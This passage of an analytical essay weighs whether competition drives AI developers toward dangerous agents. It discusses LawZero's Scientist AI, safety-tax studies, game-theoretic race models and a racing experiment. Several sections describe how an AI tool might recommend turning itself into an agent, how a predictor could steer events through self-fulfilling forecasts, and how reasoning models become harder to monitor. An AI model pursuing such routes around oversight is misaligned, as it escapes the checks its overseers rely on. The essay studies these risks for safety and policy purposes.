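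AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, shows how valuable a narrow system can be. In a 2020 assessment, its predictions for many proteins were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute later published more than 200 million predicted structures, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Bengio and colleagues cite protein folding as the best-known case of AI advancing science without a general-purpose agent.

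AlphaFold is good evidence that some large gains don't require a dangerous system. It is weaker evidence about a developer's incentives, because DeepMind gave the structures away and much of their value went to biologists. Protein folding also suited a narrow system unusually well. Unlike running a sales department, it had a precise question, decades of public measurements to learn from, and a clear test of success.

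### How a tool could become an agent

A question-answering system becomes an agent if somebody puts it in a loop. A program queries it for what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answer, sends back the result and repeats the query. Bengio and colleagues describe this loop themselves and warn that a user might build it for military or economic purposes, or even by accident. Their system keeps no memory between questions, but the surrounding program can store the history and send it with each query.

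They answer that a second copy of Scientist AI could check the questions and answers and withhold any that are too risky. That doesn't stop anyone from building an agent, but it may make the agent safer. The agent's goal is then written in ordinary code that people can read, whereas an agent trained by trial and error may have goals that nobody wrote down. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio launched in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, describes separate, auditable code as the part that takes actions. If an agent assembled from an honest predictor worked as well as a trained one, buyers could have an agent and premise 2 would still be false for that product.

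The online essay *Tools want to become agents* makes the subtler objection that the tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. It supposes that a tool has to find the best plan for reaching a goal with its owner's resources, the most useful of which is the AI itself. So for almost any goal, the best plan is some version of "turn me into an agent with that goal", and the smarter the AI, the better this plan becomes. The plan might be less explicit, such as a complicated business strategy that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or one that gets the owner to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

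One commenter on the essay argues that a tool told to do a finite task and stop wouldn't create an agent, because the agent wouldn't stop. The essay's author replies that the tool would stop after suggesting the plan, but the plan could still turn the tool into an agent. Another commenter says nobody has specified the system well enough to say how it would fail, which is a fair objection to a claim about "almost any goal".

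The objection is strongest against a system that ranks plans by how well they work. Scientist AI only estimates probabilities, so it doesn't promote any plan. But a user could ask how likely each of a million plans is to succeed and pick the highest, and that plan might well be the one that makes the system an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking for action plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents. They rely on the harm check to catch such plans, so it has to detect dangerous side effects that the user didn't notice.

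Even a pure predictor can influence the world through its answers. If all of a bank's customers read the predictor's forecasts, a forecast of a 90% chance of collapse would lead them to withdraw their money and so prove about right, while a forecast of 5% would keep them calm and also prove about right. A system that could choose between these answers would have some power over events, even though both are honest. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. By 2026 they preferred to have it predict the effect of publishing each answer, and to have explicit code choose among the answers that would come true if published, for example by taking the one with the least predicted harm. This moves the choice from the predictor to the people who write the code, who may have interests of their own.

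None of these replies addresses a rival that wants to remove the restriction. A company with its own Scientist AI could write the loop and delete the harm check for far less than the system cost to train. Bengio and colleagues agree that technical measures won't be enough, and call for laws and treaties as well. They hope countries that can get many of the benefits safely will find it easier to agree on a common rule.

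The two-firm game from the first section shows how a profitable safe design might help. At a *p* of 0.4, a firm with a limited rival expected 18 from a dangerous system and 10 from a limited one. Suppose a better safe design raises the 10 to 20 and changes nothing else. A firm with a limited rival would then do better by staying limited too. A firm whose rival is already building a dangerous system would still do better by building one as well, since it expects 5.4 instead of 1.2. So the firms would need to believe each other's assurances, but they would no longer need an enforceable contract. The safe design could therefore help a great deal even if it could be misused, provided that it really is profitable.

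### What LawZero had built by late 2026

LawZero's fullest case for its design is mathematical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider all the predictors that training might produce. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, with the harm check in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. They then group predictors by how well they score on the training objective. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* the most by which training can multiply that share. Then:

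chance of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start (*R*), and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common (*C*), the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and the theorem doesn't provide real ones. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many false reports of safety that are consistent with one another, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so nothing in training pushes it towards such consistent false reports.

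Both reasons are plausible, and the second is a real difference from how companies train agents. But the bound is only as reliable as the estimates of *C* and *R*, and a skeptic who thinks training tends to produce hidden goals will estimate a much higher *C*. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders would find it hard to verify the condition on training from a system's behaviour. The result doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse or agents built on top of the predictor. The harm check may miss a hazard if the training data contain too little information to recognise it.

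The system was still incomplete. Its first stage has to sort raw text into observed facts and claims that somebody made, and the July 2026 version of the argument lists requirements for this stage without giving a finished algorithm. The predictor can answer directly or by averaging over intermediate statements, and the two answers should agree. That may be hard, since earlier work cited in *Latent Coherence* (2026) found that language models break even simpler rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one.

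LawZero doesn't appear to have published a test comparing Scientist AI with an agent of similar size. When NVIDIA donated computing power to the project in July 2026, LawZero (2026) said the donation would be essential to training and evaluating core parts of the system at scale. So there was no measurement of how much performance a buyer would lose by choosing Scientist AI, which is the main commercial question.

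Money is part of the reason. LawZero started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The Gates Foundation added a grant in August 2025 (LawZero, 2025). OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, more than 1,300 times LawZero's starting funds. A start-up founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun to build a different kind of AI also raised more than LawZero. It was less than three months old when it raised $1.03 billion in its first round, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

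LawZero is a non-profit and offers investors no return, so its small budget is weak evidence of how profitable AI without agency could be. TRT World reported that Bengio plans to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale. He thinks a system that checks an agent must be at least as smart as the agent. If so, a company that used one to check every action might have to run two frontier systems, while a rival that skipped the checks would run only one.

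Bengio doesn't expect the market to switch to his design on its own. He acknowledges most leading laboratories still pursue agents because they hope for quick profits and lower costs, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

### How much performance safety costs

No one has measured how much performance would be lost by using Scientist AI, but researchers have measured how much ordinary models lose when they are made safer. Some of the largest losses come from training reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a 32-billion-parameter model. When the training examples were short refusals without reasoning, the model's average accuracy on mathematics and science tests fell by about 31 percentage points. When the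 examples included reasoning, accuracy fell by about 7 points, but the model gave harmful answers more often than it did after training on short refusals.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) achieved a much better trade-off between safety and reasoning in *STAR-1*. They trained reasoning models on 1,000 carefully chosen examples in which the model reasons about a safety policy before answering. Scores on four safety benchmarks rose by an average of 40%, while scores on five reasoning tests fell by an average of 1.1%. The two experiments used different models and tests, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that much of the loss in reasoning ability came from crude training examples, which a company can improve without giving up safety.

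Making a model safer doesn't always make it less capable. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that training models to be helpful and harmless lowered small models' scores on standard language tests but raised large models' scores when they had no worked examples to follow. Part of that training made the models better at following instructions, so the improvement doesn't show that training a model to refuse requests makes it smarter.

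A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter what users send to it and what it sends back. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested such filters on Anthropic's Claude. The filters raised the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed by 23.7%. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of real traffic and needed about a fortieth of the computing of a baseline filter.

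Buyers would notice some of these drawbacks. A drop of 31 points on mathematics would ruin a reasoning product, and a developer that accepted it would lose customers to one that didn't. Few people would notice a drop of 1.1%, or one extra refusal in 2,000 requests. Extra computing matters to buyers only if it makes the service slower or more expensive. On this evidence, developers can protect their models against harmful requests and still compete. But these measures mostly stop people from misusing a model. Preventing a capable agent from pursuing its own aims is a different problem, and these results don't show that solving it would have only small drawbacks.

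Buyers may also fail to notice when a model becomes less safe. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. Training that improves the model's answers can make this reasoning less informative, and a customer who sees only the better answers has no reason to complain. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor. A developer that wanted to preserve this kind of oversight might have to give up some performance, and buyers would notice that loss but not the added protection.

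## Economic models of the race

A developer that gives up performance for safety falls behind only if its rivals don't do the same. Economists analyse such situations with game theory, in which each player does what is best for itself, given what the others do. Their models of the AI race mainly concern premise 3 (that most of the harm falls on others) and premise 4 (that a developer that holds back loses to one that doesn't). The models don't test premises 1 and 2, because they assume that moving faster benefits a developer and adds to the danger.

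Developers don't race in every model that makes these assumptions. In some models, they keep racing even when disaster is likely, while in others two selfish firms can slow down without any law or contract. The difference comes mostly from whether developers in the model can see and respond to each other's moves, and whether one developer's restraint removes any danger by itself.

### Cutting corners to finish first

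*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, and a disaster at 0.

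Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ, and finishing first instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of finishing first anyway, and in that case it has only added ε to the risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance when

*s* = μ/(*en*)

provided that this is less than 1. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners.

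Disaster is more likely when teams know more about each other. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up, divided by *e*. With the same numbers, the average lead is a third with two teams, which raises the chance of disaster to 67%, and a sixth with five teams, which raises it to 83%. The risk happens to be the same if each team knows only its own capability.

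More teams generally mean more risk, but adding teams can reduce the risk if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 3% risk with two teams and 1.3% with five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

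In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can slow down in return for a rival slowing down. The model also leaves out time, so it can't show how much delay would be worthwhile.

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to calculate how much faster competing laboratories go than they would under a common rule. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. It chooses one split and keeps it for the whole period.

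The hazard rate at any moment is

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of using a system of a given capability, *k* is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. In the baseline, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. The cumulative hazard *H* is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so an *H* of 1.39 means a probability of 75%.

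A laboratory that slows down reaches each level with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months with systems that are already dangerous. Gan defines the value of a month, or *V*, as the net amount by which one more month of delay reduces *H*. When laboratories put half their computing into capability research, the extra knowledge lowers *H* by about 0.108 and the longer exposure raises it by about 0.026, so *V* is a little over 0.08, or 8.3% a month in Gan's units.

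If safety research produced no knowledge, *V* would be negative, and there would be no reason for a racing laboratory to slow down or for a common rule to require it. The case for delay in this model therefore depends entirely on safety knowledge growing with time, even while capability work slows or stops. Anyone who thinks researchers can learn little about dangerous systems before building them should expect much less from pacing than Gan does.

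### The three hurdles

In the baseline, *V* is high when laboratories move fast and falls as they slow down. They keep slowing down as long as another month of delay reduces the hazard enough to justify the delay. The hurdle is the value of *V* at which they stop slowing down, and it depends on who is choosing.

Suppose first that a common rule delays all *N* laboratories by a month. The industry's hazard falls by the full *V*. The laboratories receive their profits a month later, which costs them the monthly discount rate *r*. The prize for commercial leadership still goes to one of them, so together they lose nothing on that account. They accept the delay if

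*V* ≥ *r*

Now suppose that one laboratory decides alone, and that the prize goes to a laboratory at random, regardless of speed. Its own systems create only 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so its delay removes only *V*/*N*. It still pays *r*, so it accepts if *V*/*N* ≥ *r*, which is the same as

*V* ≥ *Nr*

In a real contest, arriving later also reduces the laboratory's chance of the prize. Gan assumes that each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much the market rewards arriving early. When all the laboratories are level, each has a 1/*N* chance of winning, and a month's delay lowers that chance by κ(*N*−1)/*N*². Let π be the prize's share of everything the industry is worth at the end. The laboratory then loses a fraction κ(*N*−1)π/*N* of its expected payoff, on top of *r*. It accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least as large as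 the two losses together. Multiplying by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N*−1)π

In the baseline, Gan assumes three laboratories, an *r* of 0.25% a month, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5. The hurdle is 0.25% under a common rule and 0.75% without a contest. In a race it is 0.75% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 8.25% (which Gan rounds to 8.3%), 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

A month's delay lowers one laboratory's chance of the prize from 33.3% to about 31.7%. This reduces its expected payoff by 2.5%, ten times the loss from receiving the money a month later. It would therefore want a hazard reduction of 2.75% in return. But only a third of the industry's hazard comes from the laboratory's own systems, so *V* has to be three times as large before it agrees to the delay.

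Premises 3 and 4 both appear in this formula. The hazard externality raises the hurdle from *r* to *Nr*, and competitive pressure adds κ(*N*−1)π. Gan applies the result to the following cases:

| Case | Computing for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
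| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The common rule nearly stops capability research. Takeoff still finishes in under six years because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, so even a tiny share of it eventually amounts to a lot. A rule that can delay takeoff by no more than a year leaves the chance of catastrophe at 47%. Most of the safety in the table therefore comes from several years of delay, which would be much harder to enforce than a one-year delay.

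The common rule is the best one for the laboratories rather than for society, because Gan's calculation leaves out customers' gains from better AI and the harm a catastrophe does to everybody else.

These results depend heavily on the number of competitors. At Gan's ratio of prize to other value, the racing hurdle is 5.0% for two laboratories, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Going from three laboratories to two cuts the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, and adding a fourth makes the laboratories put all the computing they can into research. These results assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory instead adds its own hazard, adding laboratories can lead each one to slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which include up to five laboratories.

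Gan also finds that complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every laboratory immediately published all its findings on capability, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each laboratory would also bear the full hazard its research added, because that research would advance everyone's systems. But the result depends on publication being immediate and complete. A delay of a few months would let a laboratory regain part of its head start, and a laboratory could withhold some research. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who would also read the findings, and counts only catastrophes in which AI fails or escapes control, not misuse of the published methods by others.

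### What one laboratory can achieve alone

If one of the three laboratories cuts research to 0.06% of its computing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the same limit on all three would achieve. With a milder limit, a laboratory acting alone achieves only a slightly larger share of the reduction. If one laboratory cuts research to 10%, the chance falls to 68%, whereas the same limit on all three would lower it to 52%.

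Most of the fall to 57% comes from the careful laboratory's own reduction in hazard, rather than from its rivals' response. In Gan's model, each laboratory's systems create a third of the hazard, and the careful laboratory removes nearly all of its third. If the other two had stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61%.

Whether rivals slow down depends on how much the prize is worth. When one laboratory drops back, the others become more likely to win and so have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But their odds also move closer to even, where a month's head start changes them most, which is a reason to speed up. With three laboratories, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a laboratory has without it, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline sets the prize at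 exactly this threshold. UChicago Harris (2026), summarizing work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, reports the more hopeful result that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In both models, one laboratory's restraint can lead others to slow down, but neither gives a good reason to rely on this.

A voluntary agreement doesn't hold in Gan's model. Once all the laboratories have slowed to 0.06%, another month of delay is worth only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% that each needs when choosing for itself, so each would gain by speeding up again. This supports premise 5 for voluntary promises, but it isn't evidence against enforced rules, which would work very well in this model if a government could keep them in place for years.

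### How much of this comes from the contest

Gan calibrates κ rather than measuring it. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put 50% of their computing into capability research, then sets κ to the value that makes this their best choice. At that speed, *V* is 8.25%. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 percentage points, so the contest must account for the other 7.5. As Gan acknowledges, the finding that the contest makes up most of the racing hurdle therefore follows largely from the calibration.

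The fitted value is within reason. It means that a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds by about 2.5 and gives it a 55% chance of beating two rivals who are level with each other. But the results are very sensitive to this value. If the contest is half as decisive, racing laboratories put only 8% of their computing into research and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. If it is twice as decisive, they put in the maximum, 95%, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%.

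Gan's estimate of how much danger the contest causes also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If each laboratory first has to count all the hazard from its own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the effects of the contest and of undercounting the hazard multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard will accept three times as much of it for the same improvement in its odds of winning.

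Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, its share falls to 44%. If the chance is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality alone push laboratories past the assumed 50%, so the contest isn't needed to explain the race. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%, although those estimates aren't for a takeoff at full speed.

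So the model gives decent support to the claim that premises 3 and 4 reinforce each other, but very little to any particular estimate of how much of the speed comes from the contest and how much from the hazard externality. Weakening the reward for being first would help a lot if most of the speed comes from the contest, but making developers pay for the risks they create would do more if it comes mostly from the externality.

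### When firms can respond to each other

The laboratories in Gan's model choose their research share once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and always see each other's capability. A safety threshold, which could stand for the progress of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, both firms face a risk of disaster that may grow with the distance from the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

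Until then, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at the rate e^(α*A* − β*B*). Racing makes a firm's profits grow at rate α, and a racing rival makes them shrink at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if both race.

Take the simple case in which the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. Two level firms start at the threshold. If both race forever, profits grow at α − β, and each firm expects, for every unit of current yearly profit,

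1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ)

If both pace along the threshold at speed *g*, profits grow more slowly but the firms face no hazard, and each expects

1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

Pacing is worth more than racing when the hazard λ is greater than (1 − *g*)(α − β). For example, with invented yearly rates of *r* = 0.15, α = 0.20, β = 0.10 and *g* = 0.5, pacing is worth 10 times current yearly profit. Racing would be worth 20 times current yearly profit with no hazard, 12.5 times at a hazard of 3% a year and 7.7 times at 8%. The two are worth the same at 5%.

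This only compares what the firms get if both race with what they get if both pace. It doesn't test whether either outcome is an equilibrium, because one firm might do better by racing while the other paces, or by pacing while the other races. The main theorem of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* deals with those cases, and it has two cutoffs:

| Hazard | With the invented numbers | What can last |
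|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 10% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 10% a year | Only pacing |

When the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

The lower cutoff equals the break-even point above. Whatever its rival does, a firm that races can get at least what it would get if both raced, so it won't keep pacing for less. For the upper cutoff, suppose the rival always races and a firm with a small lead has just reached the threshold. If the firm drops to speed *g* for a moment, it avoids the hazard λ but gives up (1 − *g*)α of its own profit growth. Its rival doesn't slow down, so the firm gets no relief from β. It keeps racing unless λ is greater than (1 − *g*)α.

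The distance between the two cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β, so it depends on how much a rival's progress hurts. If β were zero, firms would race below a single cutoff and pace above it. Raising β lowers the lower cutoff, so both firms start to prefer pacing together at a smaller hazard, because each loses more from the other's racing. The upper cutoff doesn't change, so they may still get stuck in a race up to the same level of hazard as before.

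Between the cutoffs, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In an example from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the leading firm expects a payoff of 0.3448 if it races at once and 0.3396 if it slows down alone until its rival catches up. The loss from slowing down is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to keep the firm racing. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, and they would do so if each had a credible assurance that the other would too, as in the two-firm example when *p* was between 0.67 and 0.87. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic described their own situation in this way, both saying they would favour slowing down if everyone else did. However, such statements are easy to make, and a firm that expected to win the race might say the same.

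Promises fail in Gan's model, but pacing can hold here without a contract because each firm can respond to cheating. If one firm speeds up, the other sees it and races too, so the cheater soon faces a hazardous race instead of enjoying a lead. Gan acknowledges that strategies of this kind could change the results of the stationary model.

The two models also differ on what one careful developer can do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so if one firm pauses above the threshold while an equally capable rival keeps racing, the danger is just as great as before. In Gan's model, each laboratory that stops removes its own share of the hazard. The first model is closer to Yudkowsky's point about the sponge. It fits a danger that comes from whichever system is the most powerful, while Gan's fits accidents that could happen separately at each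 company.

Faster progress in safety research also has opposite effects in the models. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, Gan's laboratories would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, because with less hazard remaining, a month of delay would remove less of it. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 66%, rather than to the 63% it would reach if the laboratories kept their old speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep to the threshold can then grow faster.

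Even firms that would pace from a safe start may not pause once they are well past the threshold, because they would give up growth while remaining exposed to the hazard. With the invented numbers and a hazard of 8% a year, two evenly matched firms would pause if safety could catch up within about 2.3 years, and race if it needed longer. A plan to develop at full speed now and stop when the danger becomes clear could therefore fail, since by then the safety work may be too far behind for a pause to be worthwhile.

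In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026; first published in 2025) describes a "suicide region" in which rational players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. They do so because ruin would harm a player who waits exactly as much as one who deploys, so making ruin more severe deters neither. That conclusion depends on assuming that waiting doesn't change the chance of ruin. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, slowing down can remove the danger, and a high enough hazard ends the race.

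### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

A firm can only respond to cheating it can see, and developers often have internal models that outsiders know little about. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. The model becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk only when it is deployed. A firm that secretly races during a lag of *L* years builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Once the rival notices, it can race too, but it can't catch up because both firms are then moving at top speed. With the invented numbers, a lag of two years gives the cheater a lead of one unit of capability, which keeps its profit about 10% higher than if the rival were level with it.

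Pacing can therefore last only if the lag is short enough. The formula in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* gives a limit of about 2.1 years at a hazard of 6% a year, and about 8 years at 8%. Above 10% there is no limit, because racing isn't worth it even in secret. These limits are long because the invented profits grow slowly. If profits, discounting and hazard all ran ten times as fast, the limit of 2.1 years would shrink to about eleven weeks, and a few months of secrecy could ruin an agreement that both firms wanted.

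*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines an earlier version of the problem, in which a firm that stops can never start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If detection is slow, racing until disaster strikes can also be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival noticing and following in time. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival would never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

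Better detection doesn't always help in that model. When trust is moderate, a firm that can quickly see its rival stop may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, both keep racing. Stopping immediately becomes attractive again only when detection is even faster.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, more knowledge of rivals' capabilities raised the risk, which seems to count against transparency. But the teams in its model choose their safety levels once and can use what they know only to decide how much risk to take. If firms can see a rival slow down and respond by doing the same, that knowledge lets them cooperate. Real developers can respond in either way, so publishing capabilities might make some of them more reckless and others more willing to wait. The case for transparency is stronger when developers also make some commitment about how they will use the information.

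### What the models don't measure

All these results depend on how much a head start is worth, and none of the models estimates this from data. Gan's κ and the β in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* both represent, roughly, what a developer loses when a rival gets ahead. The data on lost customers needed to test premise 4 would also help estimate this loss, especially if they showed how many customers return once the developer catches up. If most do, a lead is worth little. But if the first company to automate its own research gains a permanent lead, sales figures from earlier years would badly underestimate the pressure.

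The hazard isn't based on measurement either. Gan takes it from a scenario, and Fudenberg and Koh leave it as a variable, so their theorem can't establish which of the three regions the industry is in. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms know exactly where the safety threshold lies, which no developer knows about its own AI models.

The firms in these two models also agree about how large the danger is. Real developers and their critics disagree widely about this, and with the invented numbers, such a disagreement between the firms is enough to prevent pacing. A firm that believes the hazard is 8% a year would prefer joint pacing, worth 10 times its yearly profit, to joint racing, worth 7.7 times. A rival that believes the hazard is 1% values joint racing at 16.7 times its yearly profit, so it won't accept pacing, which is worth only 10 times. The careful firm can offer assurances and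 open its laboratory to inspectors, but the rival will still race as long as it believes the risk is that low.

All of these models treat capability as a single quantity that brings both profit and danger. A developer can get more or less of it, or get it earlier or later, but can't choose a different kind of system, such as Scientist AI. The models therefore can't show whether such a design would relieve the pressure to race. They also assume that companies calculate their own interest correctly and act on it. Managers might take more risk than the formulas predict if they enjoy winning, or less if they would feel responsible for a disaster.

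## Experiments and data on whether racing makes people cut corners

Experiments and field data can test the economic models' assumption that people in a race take less care when doing so gives them an advantage. This assumption matters most for premise 4 (that a developer that holds back loses to one that doesn't), because the threat of losing is dangerous only if developers respond to it by cutting corners.

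### An AI race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs, each as a company racing to develop a technology. The data supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk, measured by their choice among six gambles, didn't predict how they played. The claim in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses prompted by these null results, so it needs confirmation from a new experiment.

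In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player with more steps then won 100 points, worth £2. If the players tied, each got 50 points.

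The winner could still lose everything. The chance of this was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Players who tied for first place faced the same risk, but losers faced none. In a nine-round race, a player could expect to earn:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe once, rival always Safe |
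|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 103.0 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 99.4 |

At the two higher risks, pairs who always played unsafe did much worse than pairs who always played safe. But against a safe rival, a single Unsafe move was enough to win the prize, and it was very profitable even at the highest risk.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after behaviour in the other two groups had differed from their model's predictions. In a simple comparison of averages, this group differed significantly from each of the others (*p* = 0.049 both times). The difference isn't significant in their regressions, which account for the influence that paired players have on each other. One caption in the paper contradicts these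 averages, reporting more unsafe play at the higher risks.

### What predicted unsafe play

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002 in the fullest regression). For a player who had just played Safe, this would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later. The coefficient for this was 0.291 (*p* < 0.05) before the researchers took account of how the race was going, and 0.217 (only marginally significant) afterwards.

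The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead made a player less likely to choose Unsafe (−0.296, *p* = 0.048). If a level player chose Unsafe 50% of the time, a player one step behind would choose it about 57% of the time. When the regression leaves out the first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (*p* = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves showed the opposite pattern, choosing it slightly more often when they were ahead (interaction 0.466, *p* = 0.011). In a simpler regression that averages over all these situations, position has no significant effect.

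A player could get ahead in this game only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, so the players in front tended to be the ones who liked taking risks. This may hide some of the effect of falling behind. The rules could also exaggerate the effect. A player who is sure to lose runs no risk and earns 1.4 points more in every round by choosing Unsafe, so players who were far behind may have chosen it more for those points than to catch up. A player could even score more by losing on purpose. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player who matched an always-Unsafe rival for nine rounds could expect 6.8 points, whereas one who chose Safe once would lose the race, escape the risk and keep 16.6.

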